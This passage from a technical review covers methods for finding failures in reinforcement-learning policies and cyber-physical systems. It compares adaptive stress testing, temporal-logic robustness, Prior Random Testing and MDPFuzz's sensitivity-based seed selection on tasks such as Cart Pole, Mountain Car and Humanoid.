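The method is still in use. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses it for ships. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied it to a commercial self-driving truck system. The truck's planner relies largely on rules and optimisation, but the adversary treats it as a black box. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while the adversary adds noise to the truck's perception of that vehicle's position.

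In 2,000 runs with noise drawn at random from the probability model, the truck never collided. After 1,000 training episodes, the adversary caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. But Warner and colleagues had first tried 15 combinations of settings for 300 episodes each, or 4,500 episodes in all, and the collision rate ranged from 3% to 100%. Raising the constant penalty for episodes without a collision changed the rate erratically, with values of 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 giving 45%, 72%, 55% and 96%. The method's advantage is smaller if the tuning episodes are counted, though random noise would probably still have caused very few collisions in as many runs.

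Warner and colleagues compared the adversary with diffusion-based failure sampling, which generates noise sequences, keeps the 30% with the smallest minimum distance to another vehicle, trains a generative model on them and repeats. This is close to the low-reward rule, with a severity measure in place of reward. Only 3.1% of the diffusion method's 300 runs ended in a collision, but its collisions were more varied than the adversary's and much more probable, with an average log-probability of −1,491 against −2,870. The adversary was very good at causing collisions but evidently had not found the most likely ones, although finding them is its stated purpose.

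Closeness to failure also doesn't show whether the policy was at fault. In four of the nine collisions that the second method found, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash.

Much of the effort in adaptive stress testing goes into hand design. The tester has to define the failure, the miss distance, the penalties and a probability for every disturbance. For their model, Warner and colleagues chose a distribution meant as an upper bound on real sensor noise, which they didn't measure. If the probabilities or rewards are poorly chosen, the adversary can exploit them. *Dynasto* (2026), which tests driving systems, warns that adversaries may cause collisions through unrealistically aggressive driving. Pang and colleagues object that such methods need a design for each scenario and a lot of simulation, and that they look for one path to a failure when a tester wants many.

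### Robustness values

Engineers who test control systems often write requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) turned the pass-or-fail verdict into a number. In their example, a signal that drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Two signals can both meet this requirement, one by a wide margin and the other so narrowly that a little noise would make it fail. They define the robustness degree of a passing signal as the size of the disturbance it can tolerate without failing.

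Computing this exactly can be hard, so testers usually compute a cautious estimate from the parts of the formula. A simple condition such as "speed ≤ 120" has the value 120 minus the speed. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the lowest value over a period, "eventually" the highest, and "not" reverses the sign. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the requirement that a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds:

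$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 20} \bigl(120 - \text{speed}(t)\bigr)$$

With a limit of 120, a drive that peaks at 119.6 has a robustness of about 0.4, while one that peaks at 120.2 has a robustness of about −0.2 and counts as a failure. Falsification is the search for the initial state and inputs with the lowest robustness. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a learning agent for this search, and *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) uses robustness values to test learned controllers.

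If robustness replaces reward, every failure scores below zero and every clear pass scores above it. Slowness doesn't affect the score unless the requirement covers it. Fainekos and Pappas prove that if a signal has a robustness of 0.4, any signal that stays within 0.4 of it also passes. However, this guarantee applies to the system's outputs. A tiny change to the initial state can produce a very different output, so high robustness doesn't mean that all nearby initial states are safe.

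Nor does robustness ensure a downhill path to a failure. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that requirements about the car's gear produce plateaus, because gears change in whole numbers. Requirements that combine several quantities have a problem of scale. One of theirs states that if the engine stays at or below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed must stay at or below 35 for the first four. By the rules above, its robustness is

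$$\rho = \max\bigl(\text{peak engine speed} - 3000,\ 35 - \text{peak speed}\bigr)$$

with each peak taken over its own period. If the engine peaks at 3,400 and the car at 20, the robustness is 400. Raising the car's speed to 34 brings it closer to breaking the limit but leaves the value at 400. Testers can rescale the quantities, but then they have to decide how many revolutions per minute are worth one unit of speed.

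On the simple speed limit, random sampling found no violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave a language model only the ranges of ten unnamed inputs and the robustness of earlier tries. The model found a violation in nine of ten attempts, after 25.2 simulations on average. When the prompt also included the requirement and identified the throttle and brake inputs, the model succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average. The robustness value may well have helped in the first case. However, the violation they illustrate is full throttle with no braking, an extreme setting that a model might try without any guidance. In the second case, most of the gain came from knowing what the inputs meant.

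## Reward maps of four tasks and a comparison with evenly spread tests

Low reward can guide a search only if passing episodes near a failure earn less reward than those far from one. When an initial state consists of only a few numbers, a tester can check this by running the policy from thousands of random starts and mapping them, with each start coloured by the reward the policy earned from it. Lin and colleagues drew such maps for four policies. They also measured how many tests six methods needed to find a first failure. One of the six was their own method, Prior Random Testing, which does not use reward.

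They chose policies that rarely fail because they expected reward guidance to be weakest there. They repeated training until each policy failed at least once but fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random tests. They also named the hardest starts for each task, judging only from the task's definition.

| Task | Initial state | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Starts judged hardest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
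| Cart Pole | Position and speed of the cart, angle and turning speed of the pole | 226 | All four numbers at the ends of their ranges |
| Lunar Lander | Horizontal and vertical push on the craft | 164 | The strongest pushes |
| Mountain Car | Position and speed of the car | 56 | Standing still near the bottom of the valley |
| Humanoid | 47 small changes to a standing pose | 112 | The largest changes |

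### Adaptive random testing

Prior Random Testing derives from a method for ordinary programs. In *Adaptive Random Testing*, Chen, Leung and Mak (2004) observed that inputs that make a program fail often lie close together. Passing inputs then also lie close together, so the neighbours of a passing test will probably pass too, and the next test should be far from all earlier ones.

In their example, a program should check whether the sum of two numbers between 0 and 10 is greater than 4, but it checks whether the sum is greater than 3. It fails only on the narrow strip of inputs where the sum is above 3 and no more than 4. If the input (2.2, 2.2) has passed, then (2.1, 2.1) is a poor choice for the next test because it is so close. Their method draws ten random candidates and runs the one farthest from its nearest earlier test. On 12 small numerical programs with planted errors, this reduced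 the number of tests needed to find the first failure by between 1% and 52% compared with random testing, and by at least 34% on nine of them.

Even spreading can't do much better than that. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009), a later overview of such methods, describes a proof that it can save at most half the tests that random testing needs. Suppose a tester knows the size and shape of the failing region but not its location. The best plan is a grid just fine enough that one point must hit the region. If the region fills a hundredth of the input range, the grid needs about 100 points, and going through them in any order reaches the failing one after about 50 tests on average, compared with 100 for random testing. To save more than half, a tester needs information about where the failures are.

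Calculating distances also takes time. In *Adaptive random testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) tried the method on 3,727 programs with planted errors, using nearly ten trillion tests, and found it highly inefficient even on trivial problems. On a program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. This matters less when testing policies, because a simulator run usually takes much longer than a few distance calculations.

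### Prior Random Testing

Lin and colleagues place each new test in the emptiest part of the range, at the point farthest from its nearest existing test. This point is easy to find in one dimension. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 1 and the existing tests are at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The method tests 1 next, because it is 0.3 from the nearest test, while 0.5, the midpoint of the widest gap, is only 0.2 from the nearest test. The next test would be 0.5, followed by 0.85, halfway between 0.7 and 1.

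The example shows why the method favours the ends of a range. A test in the middle of a gap is only half the gap's width from its neighbours, while a test at the end of the range can be the full width away. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) lists a similar preference for edges among the weaknesses of several earlier methods and describes many attempts to remove it. Lin and colleagues keep the preference because in three of their four tasks the starts they judged hardest are at the ends of the ranges.

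In Mountain Car, the hardest starts should be in the middle of the range, so they flip each half. On a range from 0 to 1, both 0 and 1 become 0.5, and 0.6 becomes 0.9. The tests stay evenly spread, but the early ones that would have been at the ends are now in the middle.

The method doesn't always pick the exact midpoint of a gap. It draws the new value as

$$x = m \pm u^{\lambda} h$$

where $m$ is the midpoint, $h$ is half the width of the gap, $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the sign is random. The setting $\lambda$ expresses how much the tester trusts the judgement about hard starts. With $\lambda = 1$, every value in the gap is equally likely. With the value of 20 that Lin and colleagues use, about 89% of draws fall within a tenth of $h$ from the midpoint, which means between 0.48 and 0.52 for the gap from 0.3 to 0.7. At the end of a range, the value can only move inwards.

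Finding the emptiest point exactly is too slow when there are many dimensions, so the method sets the new test's coordinates one at a time. It finds the dimension with the widest gap relative to its range and sets that coordinate. Then it keeps only the existing tests with the closest values in that dimension and uses them to find the widest gap in the remaining dimensions. With 99 existing tests, it keeps the nearest tenth when there are two dimensions and about 91% at each step when there are 47.

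None of this requires states, actions or rewards, so the tester can write all the tests before running any. The method does require a person to judge which starts are hard. Lin and colleagues suggest larger obstacles for the two-legged walker and more vehicles on the road for driving in CARLA. They also test easier starts, because Eniser and colleagues had shown that a policy can succeed at a hard task and fail an easier one.

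### Tests needed to find a first failure

The other five methods are random testing, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, QD and G-Model. QD is the search from *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, and G-Model trains a generative model to propose tests. The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 runs of each method.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
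| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 (without density) |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | at least 96,192 | 4,008 |

Prior Random Testing needed 87% fewer tests than random testing on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 80% fewer on Mountain Car and 58% fewer on Humanoid. The savings on the first three tasks are far above one half, the most that even spreading alone can achieve, so the prior judgement about hard starts must have contributed. Its contribution on Humanoid is less clear. The policy's failure rate implies that random testing would need about 893 tests on average, and compared with that figure the saving is only 41%, which even spreading could in principle achieve without a prior. The six methods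 compared don't include Prior Random Testing without its prior, so the results don't show how much of the saving came from the prior and how much from even spreading.

The averages are also rough. With 20 runs, the average for random testing is accurate only to within about 44%, at 95% confidence. Chen, Leung and Mak used 3,000 runs for each program to get within 5%. Huang and colleagues cite a guideline of at least 1,000 runs, with exceptions for slow systems. Cart Pole is not slow. Random testing took 15 seconds on average to find a failure, so 1,000 runs would have taken about four hours. Still, a gap as large as the one between 63 and 492 is very unlikely to be due to chance. If you pick one run of each method on Cart Pole, random testing needs more tests in 89% of cases.

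Prior Random Testing took almost no time to choose its tests. On Cart Pole it took about 30 milliseconds per test, including the simulation, compared with 31 for random testing and about 199 for MDPFuzz. But selection time grows with the square of the number of tests, so Arcuri and Briand's objection could still apply to a search that runs hundreds of thousands of tests.

### Cart Pole

On the map of Cart Pole, the failing starts lie on the left side and all the passing starts have the same colour, so reward cannot guide the search towards failures.

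The lack of a useful signal explains why MDPFuzz and CureFuzz did no better than random testing, but it should not by itself have made them worse, and they needed more than four times as many tests. The likely reason is that both tools mutate starts that passed, changing them only slightly, so most of their tests stay in areas where the policy does well. If the failures are concentrated in one small area, few of the stored starts are close enough to reach it, whereas any random test can land there. Lin and colleagues similarly explain that random testing spreads its tests over the whole range, while the guided tools concentrate many of theirs in a few places.

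### Lunar Lander

In Lunar Lander the reward does vary among passing starts, but a low reward there doesn't indicate that failures are nearby. Starts in the centre of the map, where the push on the craft is weak, earn low rewards but pass, while the failures are in the lower right. MDPFuzz's tests gathered in the centre, where a search for low reward would go.

MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and QD needed between 567 and 616 tests, about as many as the 533 that random testing needed. The policy's failure rate implies that random testing would need about 610 on average over many runs. Any harm from following the reward was too small to detect in 20 runs. Prior Random Testing needed 70 tests, because the failures occur where the pushes are strong.

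### Mountain Car

Mountain Car is the only task whose map has the structure that reward guidance requires. The failures lie around a position of −0.3 and a speed of zero, and low-reward initial states surround them, so a search that moves towards lower rewards also moves towards the failures. MDPFuzz needed 96 tests, QD 656 and CureFuzz 1,502, compared with 2,177 for random testing.

All three tools use reward, but CureFuzz needed almost 16 times as many tests as MDPFuzz. MDPFuzz concentrated its tests on a ring that matches the low-reward area, while CureFuzz spread its tests nearly as widely as random testing. So the result depends both on whether the reward is helpful and on how strongly the tool follows it.

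The figure of 96 also overstates MDPFuzz's efficiency, because it leaves out the 2,000 passing episodes in the seed pool. Lin and colleagues gave CureFuzz the same head start. In practice, a tester would often find the first failure while collecting those episodes. At the measured failure rates, 2,000 random tests contain at least one failure 67% of the time on Mountain Car, 89% on Humanoid, 96% on Lunar Lander and 99% on Cart Pole. If a tester stopped at the first failure, including any found during the preparation, MDPFuzz would need about 1,230 tests on average for Mountain Car. That is roughly 30% fewer than the 1,790 or so for random testing, but well above the 444 for Prior Random Testing, which needs no preparation.

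Prior Random Testing performed this well even though its prior was partly wrong. It put its first tests around a position of −0.5, but the failures were around −0.3, a fifth of the range away. Lin and colleagues think this mistake slowed the method down. This seems right because its tests were densest in an area the policy could handle.

### Humanoid

The humanoid's initial state has 47 dimensions, so a two-dimensional map leaves out 45 of them. Lin and colleagues checked all 1,081 pairs of dimensions and chose the pair in which the failures cluster most. They plotted only the 10,000 starts with the lowest rewards out of 100,000. On this map, some failures are next to starts with medium rewards but are also surrounded by starts with high rewards. A search for low reward may therefore reach a failure quickly or move away from it, depending on where it begins.

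The results, like the map, are mixed. The longest of the 20 runs took 7,858 tests for CureFuzz, 7,992 for QD and 5,135 for MDPFuzz, compared with 3,069 for random testing and 1,461 for Prior Random Testing. Such long runs raise the averages considerably. Without its longest run, CureFuzz's average would fall from 1,117 tests to about 762.

Prior Random Testing's lead on Humanoid is therefore uncertain. Lin and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of the runs, to check whether it needed fewer tests than each of the other methods. The p-values were 0.21 against CureFuzz and 0.17 against QD, so chance could explain both differences. The p-values were lower against random testing (0.01) and MDPFuzz (0.03), but 0.03 is weak evidence when the same table contains 20 such comparisons.

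Lin and colleagues ran MDPFuzz without its density calculation in this comparison, because the calculation took about 553 seconds for a single start and would have taken more than 12 days for the 2,000 prepared starts. That left low reward for keeping mutants and sensitivity for picking seeds. In this form, MDPFuzz needed 1,268 tests, almost exactly as many as random testing. This is the only result in the study that separates reward from density, and it gives no evidence that low reward and sensitivity together helped on this task. But with 20 runs, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

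### How far apart the tests were

Lin and colleagues also had each method generate 10,000 tests and used nearest-neighbour entropy to measure how widely the tests were spread. Prior Random Testing had the highest score on every task. Using distances to the tenth-nearest neighbour, it scored 0.45 on Cart Pole against 0.21 for random testing, about 0.1 against 0.02 on both Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, and 14.95 against 14.69 on Humanoid.

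These scores are easier to judge as distances. Dividing the difference between two scores by the number of dimensions gives the logarithm of the ratio between their typical distances. By that calculation, the tests of Prior Random Testing were further from their neighbours than random tests were, by about 6% on Cart Pole, 3 to 4% on Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, and 0.6% on Humanoid. Huang and colleagues report that some forms of adaptive random testing spread their tests less evenly than random testing once there are more than a few dimensions. Prior Random Testing did not do so on these four tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest that greater diversity may explain why it had no very long runs on Humanoid, but the 0.6% difference makes that doubtful.

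MDPFuzz's score on Humanoid depended heavily on the choice of neighbour. It was −40.5 with the fifth-nearest neighbour, 2.4 with the tenth and 14.7 with the twentieth. The last score is close to random testing's 15.2. This suggests that MDPFuzz's tests formed small clusters of near-copies, and that the clusters were well spread out.

QD and G-Model had much lower scores. After QD finds a failure, it keeps mutating that failure, so it finds many of the same kind. On Cart Pole, it missed a second group of failures, in which the cart starts at the far left with no speed. G-Model's training did not converge, and it proposed tests outside the permitted ranges. Lin and colleagues moved these tests to the nearest edge, which was especially unhelpful on Mountain Car because the failures there are well inside the ranges. In 19 of the 20 runs, G-Model found no failure in 100,000 tests. In the other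 run, it found one at test 23,851.

### Block-shaped and point-shaped failures

Spreading tests evenly works only if failing inputs lie close together. Chen, Leung and Mak distinguish three patterns of failing inputs: blocks, where they fill one or a few compact areas; strips, like the one in their example; and points, where they are scattered over the whole range. If failures are isolated points, the tester learns nothing about neighbouring inputs from a passing test, and evenly spread tests have little advantage over random ones.

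To see which failure patterns policies have, Lin and colleagues trained nine policies with eight different training algorithms, three for each task except Humanoid, and ran up to 100,000 tests on each. They found blocks of failures in the areas they had judged hard, and these blocks appeared in the same task under different training algorithms. There were also isolated failures elsewhere, which Prior Random Testing found only slowly. They conclude that the location of the main block depends mostly on the task rather than the policy, so a tester can predict it without knowing how the policy was trained. Nine policies on three simple tasks are limited evidence for a general rule, but the result supports using task difficulty as a prior.

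Humanoid was too large for this analysis. Its initial state has 47 numbers, and testing every combination of two values for each would take about 140 trillion tests. Huang and colleagues list three conditions that favour adaptive random testing: a low failure rate, few dimensions, and a small number of compact failing areas. The policies for the three simpler tasks largely meet these conditions. The humanoid policy has a low failure rate, but its initial state has many dimensions and the shape of its failing areas is unknown. This is consistent with the weaker result on Humanoid.

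### Where a prior is hard to choose

In each of these tasks, a person can tell from a short description which starts are hard. The tester also sets the ranges, and so decides where they end. Lin and colleagues chose ranges in which the hardest starts were still solvable, so in three of the four tasks the hardest permitted starts lie where their method searches first. The method would lose much of its advantage if the ranges stopped well short of difficult starts, or if the numbers describing the initial state had no obvious hard end.

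It also requires every number to vary independently within its own range. When some combinations are invalid, Lin and colleagues propose generating tests in a larger box that contains all the valid ones and discarding the rest. In CARLA, a valid start has to meet many unstated constraints, so a tester might have to discard most of the tests and would need a way to recognise the invalid ones.

The other tools were at a disadvantage too. Most were built to find as many failures as possible, which Lin and colleagues give as the first reason why some did worse than random testing. QD, for example, starts to produce many failures only after it has found one. Some of the settings were also guesses. The paper on CureFuzz doesn't state its settings, so Lin and colleagues took them from the published code, which differs from the paper's formulas. For QD, they adapted the settings for three of the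 four tasks from a taxi simulation. Better settings might have narrowed the gap, but they couldn't have given the low-reward rule any useful signal on Cart Pole.

Lin and colleagues plan to find failures quickly with Prior Random Testing, then search the area around them with one of the other methods.

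## Sensitivity to the initial state

MDPFuzz uses the cumulative reward again when it picks seeds, favouring those with high sensitivity. Pang and colleagues expect mutating these seeds to produce more varied behaviour.

To estimate the sensitivity of a seed, the fuzzer adds a small random change $\Delta$ to its initial state and runs the policy again. If the original episode earned $r$ and the changed one earned $r_\Delta$, the sensitivity is

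$$E = \frac{|r - r_\Delta|}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

where $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the size of the change: the square root of the sum of its squared components. The fuzzer picks each seed with a probability equal to its own sensitivity divided by the sum of all sensitivities in the pool.

Suppose the pool holds three seeds that each earned 100 points, and the fuzzer changes each one by 0.1.

| Seed | Reward | Reward after the change | Sensitivity | Selection probability |
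| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 98 | 20 | 4.8% |
| B | 100 | 60 | 400 | 95.2% |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Seed B would have the same sensitivity if its changed episode had earned 140 points, because the formula uses only the size of the difference. The fuzzer never picks seed C because it estimates each seed's sensitivity only once, when the seed enters the pool.

Estimating sensitivity takes one extra run for every seed in the initial pool and for every mutant that the fuzzer keeps. If the fuzzer keeps half of its mutants, a third of its runs during fuzzing are for these estimates. The policy can fail in these runs too, but the published algorithm uses only their reward and doesn't record the failures.

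The formula also needs a meaningful measure of the size of a change. For the two-legged walker, Pang and colleagues mutate the terrain by adding whole numbers to the codes for ground types, and they describe the changes used for sensitivity as similar. The size of a change then depends on the arbitrary numbering of the types. In CARLA, where Mazouni and Gotlieb count 406 numbers in the initial state, dividing by the size of the change may barely alter the ranking of the seeds. If a tester adds standard normal noise to 400 numbers, the size is almost always between 18 and 22. If the tester adds noise to only one number, the size can be close to zero, and dividing by it can turn a trivial difference in reward into a huge sensitivity.

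### A slope rather than a level

Sensitivity estimates how steeply the reward changes around a seed, while the low-reward signal uses the reward itself. For example, the constructed robot earns $300 - 10x$ points for climbing a step of $x$ cm and falls if the step is higher than 19 cm. Its reward changes by 10 points per centimetre at both 6 cm and 18 cm, so both seeds have a sensitivity of 10. Only the reward distinguishes them, because it is 240 at 6 cm and 120 at 18 cm, where the robot is closer to a fall.

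With a change of 0.1 cm, the estimate reveals the danger only for steps above 18.9 cm. Raising an 18.95 cm step by 0.1 cm makes the robot fall, and the reward drops from 110.5 to −100, which gives a sensitivity of 2,105. Lowering the same step by 0.1 cm gives a sensitivity of 10. A larger change would detect the fall from a lower starting step. For example, raising an 18 cm step by 1.5 cm gives a sensitivity of about 147.

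Reward and sensitivity would be more useful together. If failures begin where the reward falls to $r_{\text{fail}}$, and the reward falls steadily on the way there, the distance from a seed to the nearest failure is roughly

$$\frac{r - r_{\text{fail}}}{E}$$

Suppose failures begin at a reward of 0. Dividing a seed's reward by its sensitivity then gives its approximate distance from a failure. This distance is about 0.25 for a seed with a reward of 100 and a sensitivity of 400, 0.5 for one with a reward of 10 and a sensitivity of 20, and 2.5 for one with a reward of 1,000 and a sensitivity of 400. MDPFuzz doesn't use the level of reward to choose seeds, so it would pick the third seed twenty times as often as the second, although the third is five times as far from a failure.

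### Tampered observations

Pang and colleagues took the idea of sensitivity from adversarial attacks, which add small errors to a policy's observations, often at every step, and leave the real situation unchanged. A sensitivity estimate instead changes the initial state once and lets the policy observe it correctly. For example, a policy could handle a car that starts half a metre to the left and still crash if its camera were half a metre out of place.

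*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) gives an example with X-VLA, a robot policy that works from camera images. The policy completed 68.2% of 1,000 test cases with the usual camera view. Its success rate fell to 1.3% when the view was changed from the start, and to 12.4% when the same change was made midway through the task. The initial states were the same in all three conditions, so an estimate based only on moving the robot and the objects would have missed this weakness.

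Good results from the start of a task are also weak evidence that a policy can recover later. In *RoboRecover* (2026), six policies each succeeded in at least 85.17% of trials from the standard starts of LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. When trials began from states the robot had reached after going off course, the best policy succeeded in only 64.40%.

### Chaotic dependence on the initial state

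A policy and its environment form a chaotic system if tiny differences between two starts grow exponentially while the states stay within a limited range. After $t$ steps, a small initial gap $\delta_0$ has grown to about

$$\delta_t \approx e^{\lambda t}\,\delta_0$$

where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. A negative exponent means that the two episodes converge.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated this exponent for seven simulated control tasks. They trained policies with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 and changed the initial states by 0.0001. The exponent was positive for all three algorithms on the four tasks that involve a walking or running body. For Dreamer V3 on a walking task it was 0.16, so the gap grew by about 17% per step and would be 10,000 times as large after 57 steps. In one example, the same walker started with its torso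 tilted by up to 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The episodes diverged after about 50 steps and earned noticeably different total rewards.

The instability could come from the policy or the environment. When Young and Pugeault replaced the policy with one that takes no actions, the exponent was zero on every task, and they conclude that the learned policies influence stability. This comparison is weak for the walker, because a body that does nothing presumably collapses and lies still. Better evidence is that, on the two cart-pole tasks, SAC and TD3 produced stable policies while Dreamer V3 produced mildly chaotic ones. Penalising divergence during training also cut Dreamer V3's exponent on a standing task from 0.169 to 0.065, while its reward fell only from 973 to 962. A single sensitivity estimate can't separate the two causes, but a tester could run a second policy from the same pair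 of initial states and see if its reward changes as much.

Chaos is a problem for the formula because the difference in reward may not shrink as the change in the initial state gets smaller. If changes of 0.1 and 0.001 both alter the reward by 40 points, the sensitivities are 400 and 40,000, so neither number can be read as a slope. Young and Pugeault varied the size of a change along one direction and found that the total reward rose and fell irregularly. The reward from one nearby run is therefore a weak predictor of the reward from a slightly different mutant.

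Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, derive a limit on this effect. Suppose the reward at each step changes by at most $K_R$ per unit of difference in the state, and a gap between two states grows by at most a factor of $K_f$ per step. Without discounting of later rewards, the sensitivity of a $T$-step episode is then at most

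$$K_R\,\frac{K_f^{\,T} - 1}{K_f - 1}$$

With $K_R = 1$ and $K_f = 1.1$, the limit is about 16 for 10 steps and about 138,000 for 100 steps. The actual sensitivity can be far lower, but long episodes allow very high values that are unrelated to danger.

Unlike random noise, chaos always produces the same episode from the same start. Repeating a run therefore doesn't average out the variation, but averaging over many nearby starts might. Rudd-Jones and colleagues prove that the distribution of returns can change smoothly with the start even when single episodes diverge. Their proof requires some randomness in the environment to blur the differences. Its conditions fail in a fully deterministic chaotic system, which is what testers create when they fix the simulator's random numbers.

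States can also diverge without much effect on reward. Dreamer V3's cart-pole policies kept moving within a high-reward region, so their total reward was stable. This matters for CureFuzz, which replaces the difference in reward with the distance between the final states of the two episodes. He and colleagues call this distance "robustness", although a high value means a less robust policy, and they don't divide it by the size of the change. It can still differ between seeds when every pass earns the same reward. But it would be high for a walker that ends up in a different place after an equally safe walk, and low for a car that narrowly misses a wall and then parks in its usual spot.

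### Boundary states

A high sensitivity may mean that a seed is close to the border between passing and failing, as with the step of 18.95 cm. That border depends on the policy, but the environment also has a border beyond which no policy can succeed. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) defines this second border using two kinds of state. A bad state is one from which every policy reaches an unsafe state with probability 1. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action there can lead to a bad state.

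Suppose a car drives towards a wall, needs 50 metres to stop and covers one metre per time step. At 49 metres from the wall, it is in a bad state. At 50.5 metres, it is in a boundary state, since it can avoid the wall only if it brakes in the current time step.

Tappler and colleagues find boundary states without using the policy under test. A depth-first search tries actions in the simulator and backtracks whenever it reaches an unsafe state, until it finds a path to the goal. In their small example, the successful path runs through states 0, 1, 6, 7 and 10. The search reaches dead ends after states 1 and 7, so those are boundary states. If an action can have several outcomes, the search repeats it. The search needs 22 repetitions to have a 90% chance of seeing an outcome with a probability of 0.1.

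To test a policy, Tappler and colleagues replay the actions of the successful path up to a boundary state, or a few steps before or after it, and then let the policy take over. The policy fails if it reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps. They used this method on policies that play Super Mario Bros. The replayed actions keep the episode coherent, but the policy might never have reached its starting state on its own.

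Any avoidable failure passes through a boundary state, because the last state before the first bad one is a boundary state by definition. This makes boundary states good places to test, but sensitivity doesn't reliably identify them. A policy that always brakes in time earns almost the same reward from 50.5 metres as from 50.6, so its sensitivity there is low if the fuzzer moves the car away from the wall. If the fuzzer moves the car a metre closer, even a perfect policy crashes and the sensitivity is high. A fuzzer that favours high sensitivity may therefore run many tests from starts that no policy could survive, unless it checks that each one is solvable.

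The definition of a bad state is also very strict. A state from which the best possible policy crashes 99% of the time doesn't count as bad.

### Easier versions of a task

A tester who knows that one of two similar starts is easier can also use the pair to check the policy for bugs. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) prove in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* that a policy has a bug if it fails more often on the easier start.

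The proof takes one line. Let $t$ be an easier version of state $s$, $P(\pi, s)$ the probability that policy $\pi$ fails from $s$, and $P^{*}(s)$ the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve. If the policy does worse on $t$ than on $s$, then

$$P(\pi, t) > P(\pi, s) \ge P^{*}(s) \ge P^{*}(t)$$

so some policy does better on $t$ than the one under test.

Sensitivity doesn't distinguish between changes that make the initial state easier and changes that make it harder. A policy might crash only after the tester adds a car to the road, or only after the tester removes one. The reward may change by the same amount in both cases, but the added car might have made the crash unavoidable. The tester therefore doesn't need to know which initial state is easier, but can't tell from sensitivity alone whether the policy is at fault.

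For each state that the policy failed on, Eniser and colleagues tried up to 500 slightly harder versions, looking for one that it passed. They used the same random numbers in the simulator for both runs in each comparison. In a highway driving game small enough for them to work out exactly which failures were avoidable, the rule identified an average of 71.2 out of 79.8. In a lunar landing task, a separate search found that at least half of the failures were unavoidable, probably because they generated test states by letting the craft take random actions, which can leave it unable to land safely whatever the policy does.

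Eniser and colleagues also tried a variant that estimates each failure probability from 50 runs with different random numbers. It reports a bug as soon as one harder version of a state shows fewer failures than the original. This risks false bug reports because the variant can make up to 500 comparisons. If both states truly fail 10% of the time, the harder one will show fewer failures in about 43% of comparisons by chance. They leave proper statistical tests to future work.

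### Where the sensitivity estimate misleads

In Cart Pole, every passing episode earns the same 500 points, so a seed has a sensitivity of zero unless its changed episode fails. If every seed in the pool has a sensitivity of zero, the selection rule divides zero by zero. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the original MDPFuzz code doesn't handle this case. Suppose only one seed's changed episode fails, and the pole falls at step 300 after a change of 0.1. That seed gets a sensitivity of 2,000, and the fuzzer picks it every time until another seed with a positive sensitivity enters the pool. The seed is sensible to mutate, but until then the search depends on a single starting point.

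A bug can have the same effect as flat reward. In Coop Navi, a task where three agents have to reach landmarks without colliding, the original code calculated the changed starts for the initial pool but didn't use them. It would have run the same start twice and found no difference if a second bug hadn't filled the pool with the final states of episodes. According to Mazouni and Gotlieb, fixing only the second bug would have made all the initial sensitivities zero and crashed the program. The original results on this task therefore don't show whether sensitivity helps.

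Sensitivity is high only at the edge of a region where every start fails. For example, the climbing robot falls on every step between 19 and 20 cm and earns −100 each time, so a seed at 19.5 cm has a sensitivity of zero even though every mutant close to it would fail. This hardly affects a search for a first failure, but a tester who wants to know how far the region extends would have to find its interior some other way.

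**A jump in reward without danger.** In the variant of the climbing task where the robot jumps onto steps higher than 12 cm, its reward for those steps is $340 - 10x$. Raising the step from 11.95 to 12.05 cm increases the reward from 180.5 to 219.5, a sensitivity of 390. The fuzzer would pick this seed 39 times as often as one at 18 cm, although the robot climbs both steps safely and 18 cm is much closer to the height at which it falls.

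**Random environments.** Chance differences in reward can be mistaken for sensitivity to the initial state. When the reward varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs from the same start differ by about 5.6 points on average. Dividing that by a change of 0.1 in the initial state gives a sensitivity of 56, nearly three times that of seed A in the first example. Seeds on busy roads with unpredictable traffic would get more tests just because their rewards vary more. Halving the noise by averaging takes four times as many runs. Using the same random numbers for both episodes takes less computation, but a small change at the start can alter when each number is used.

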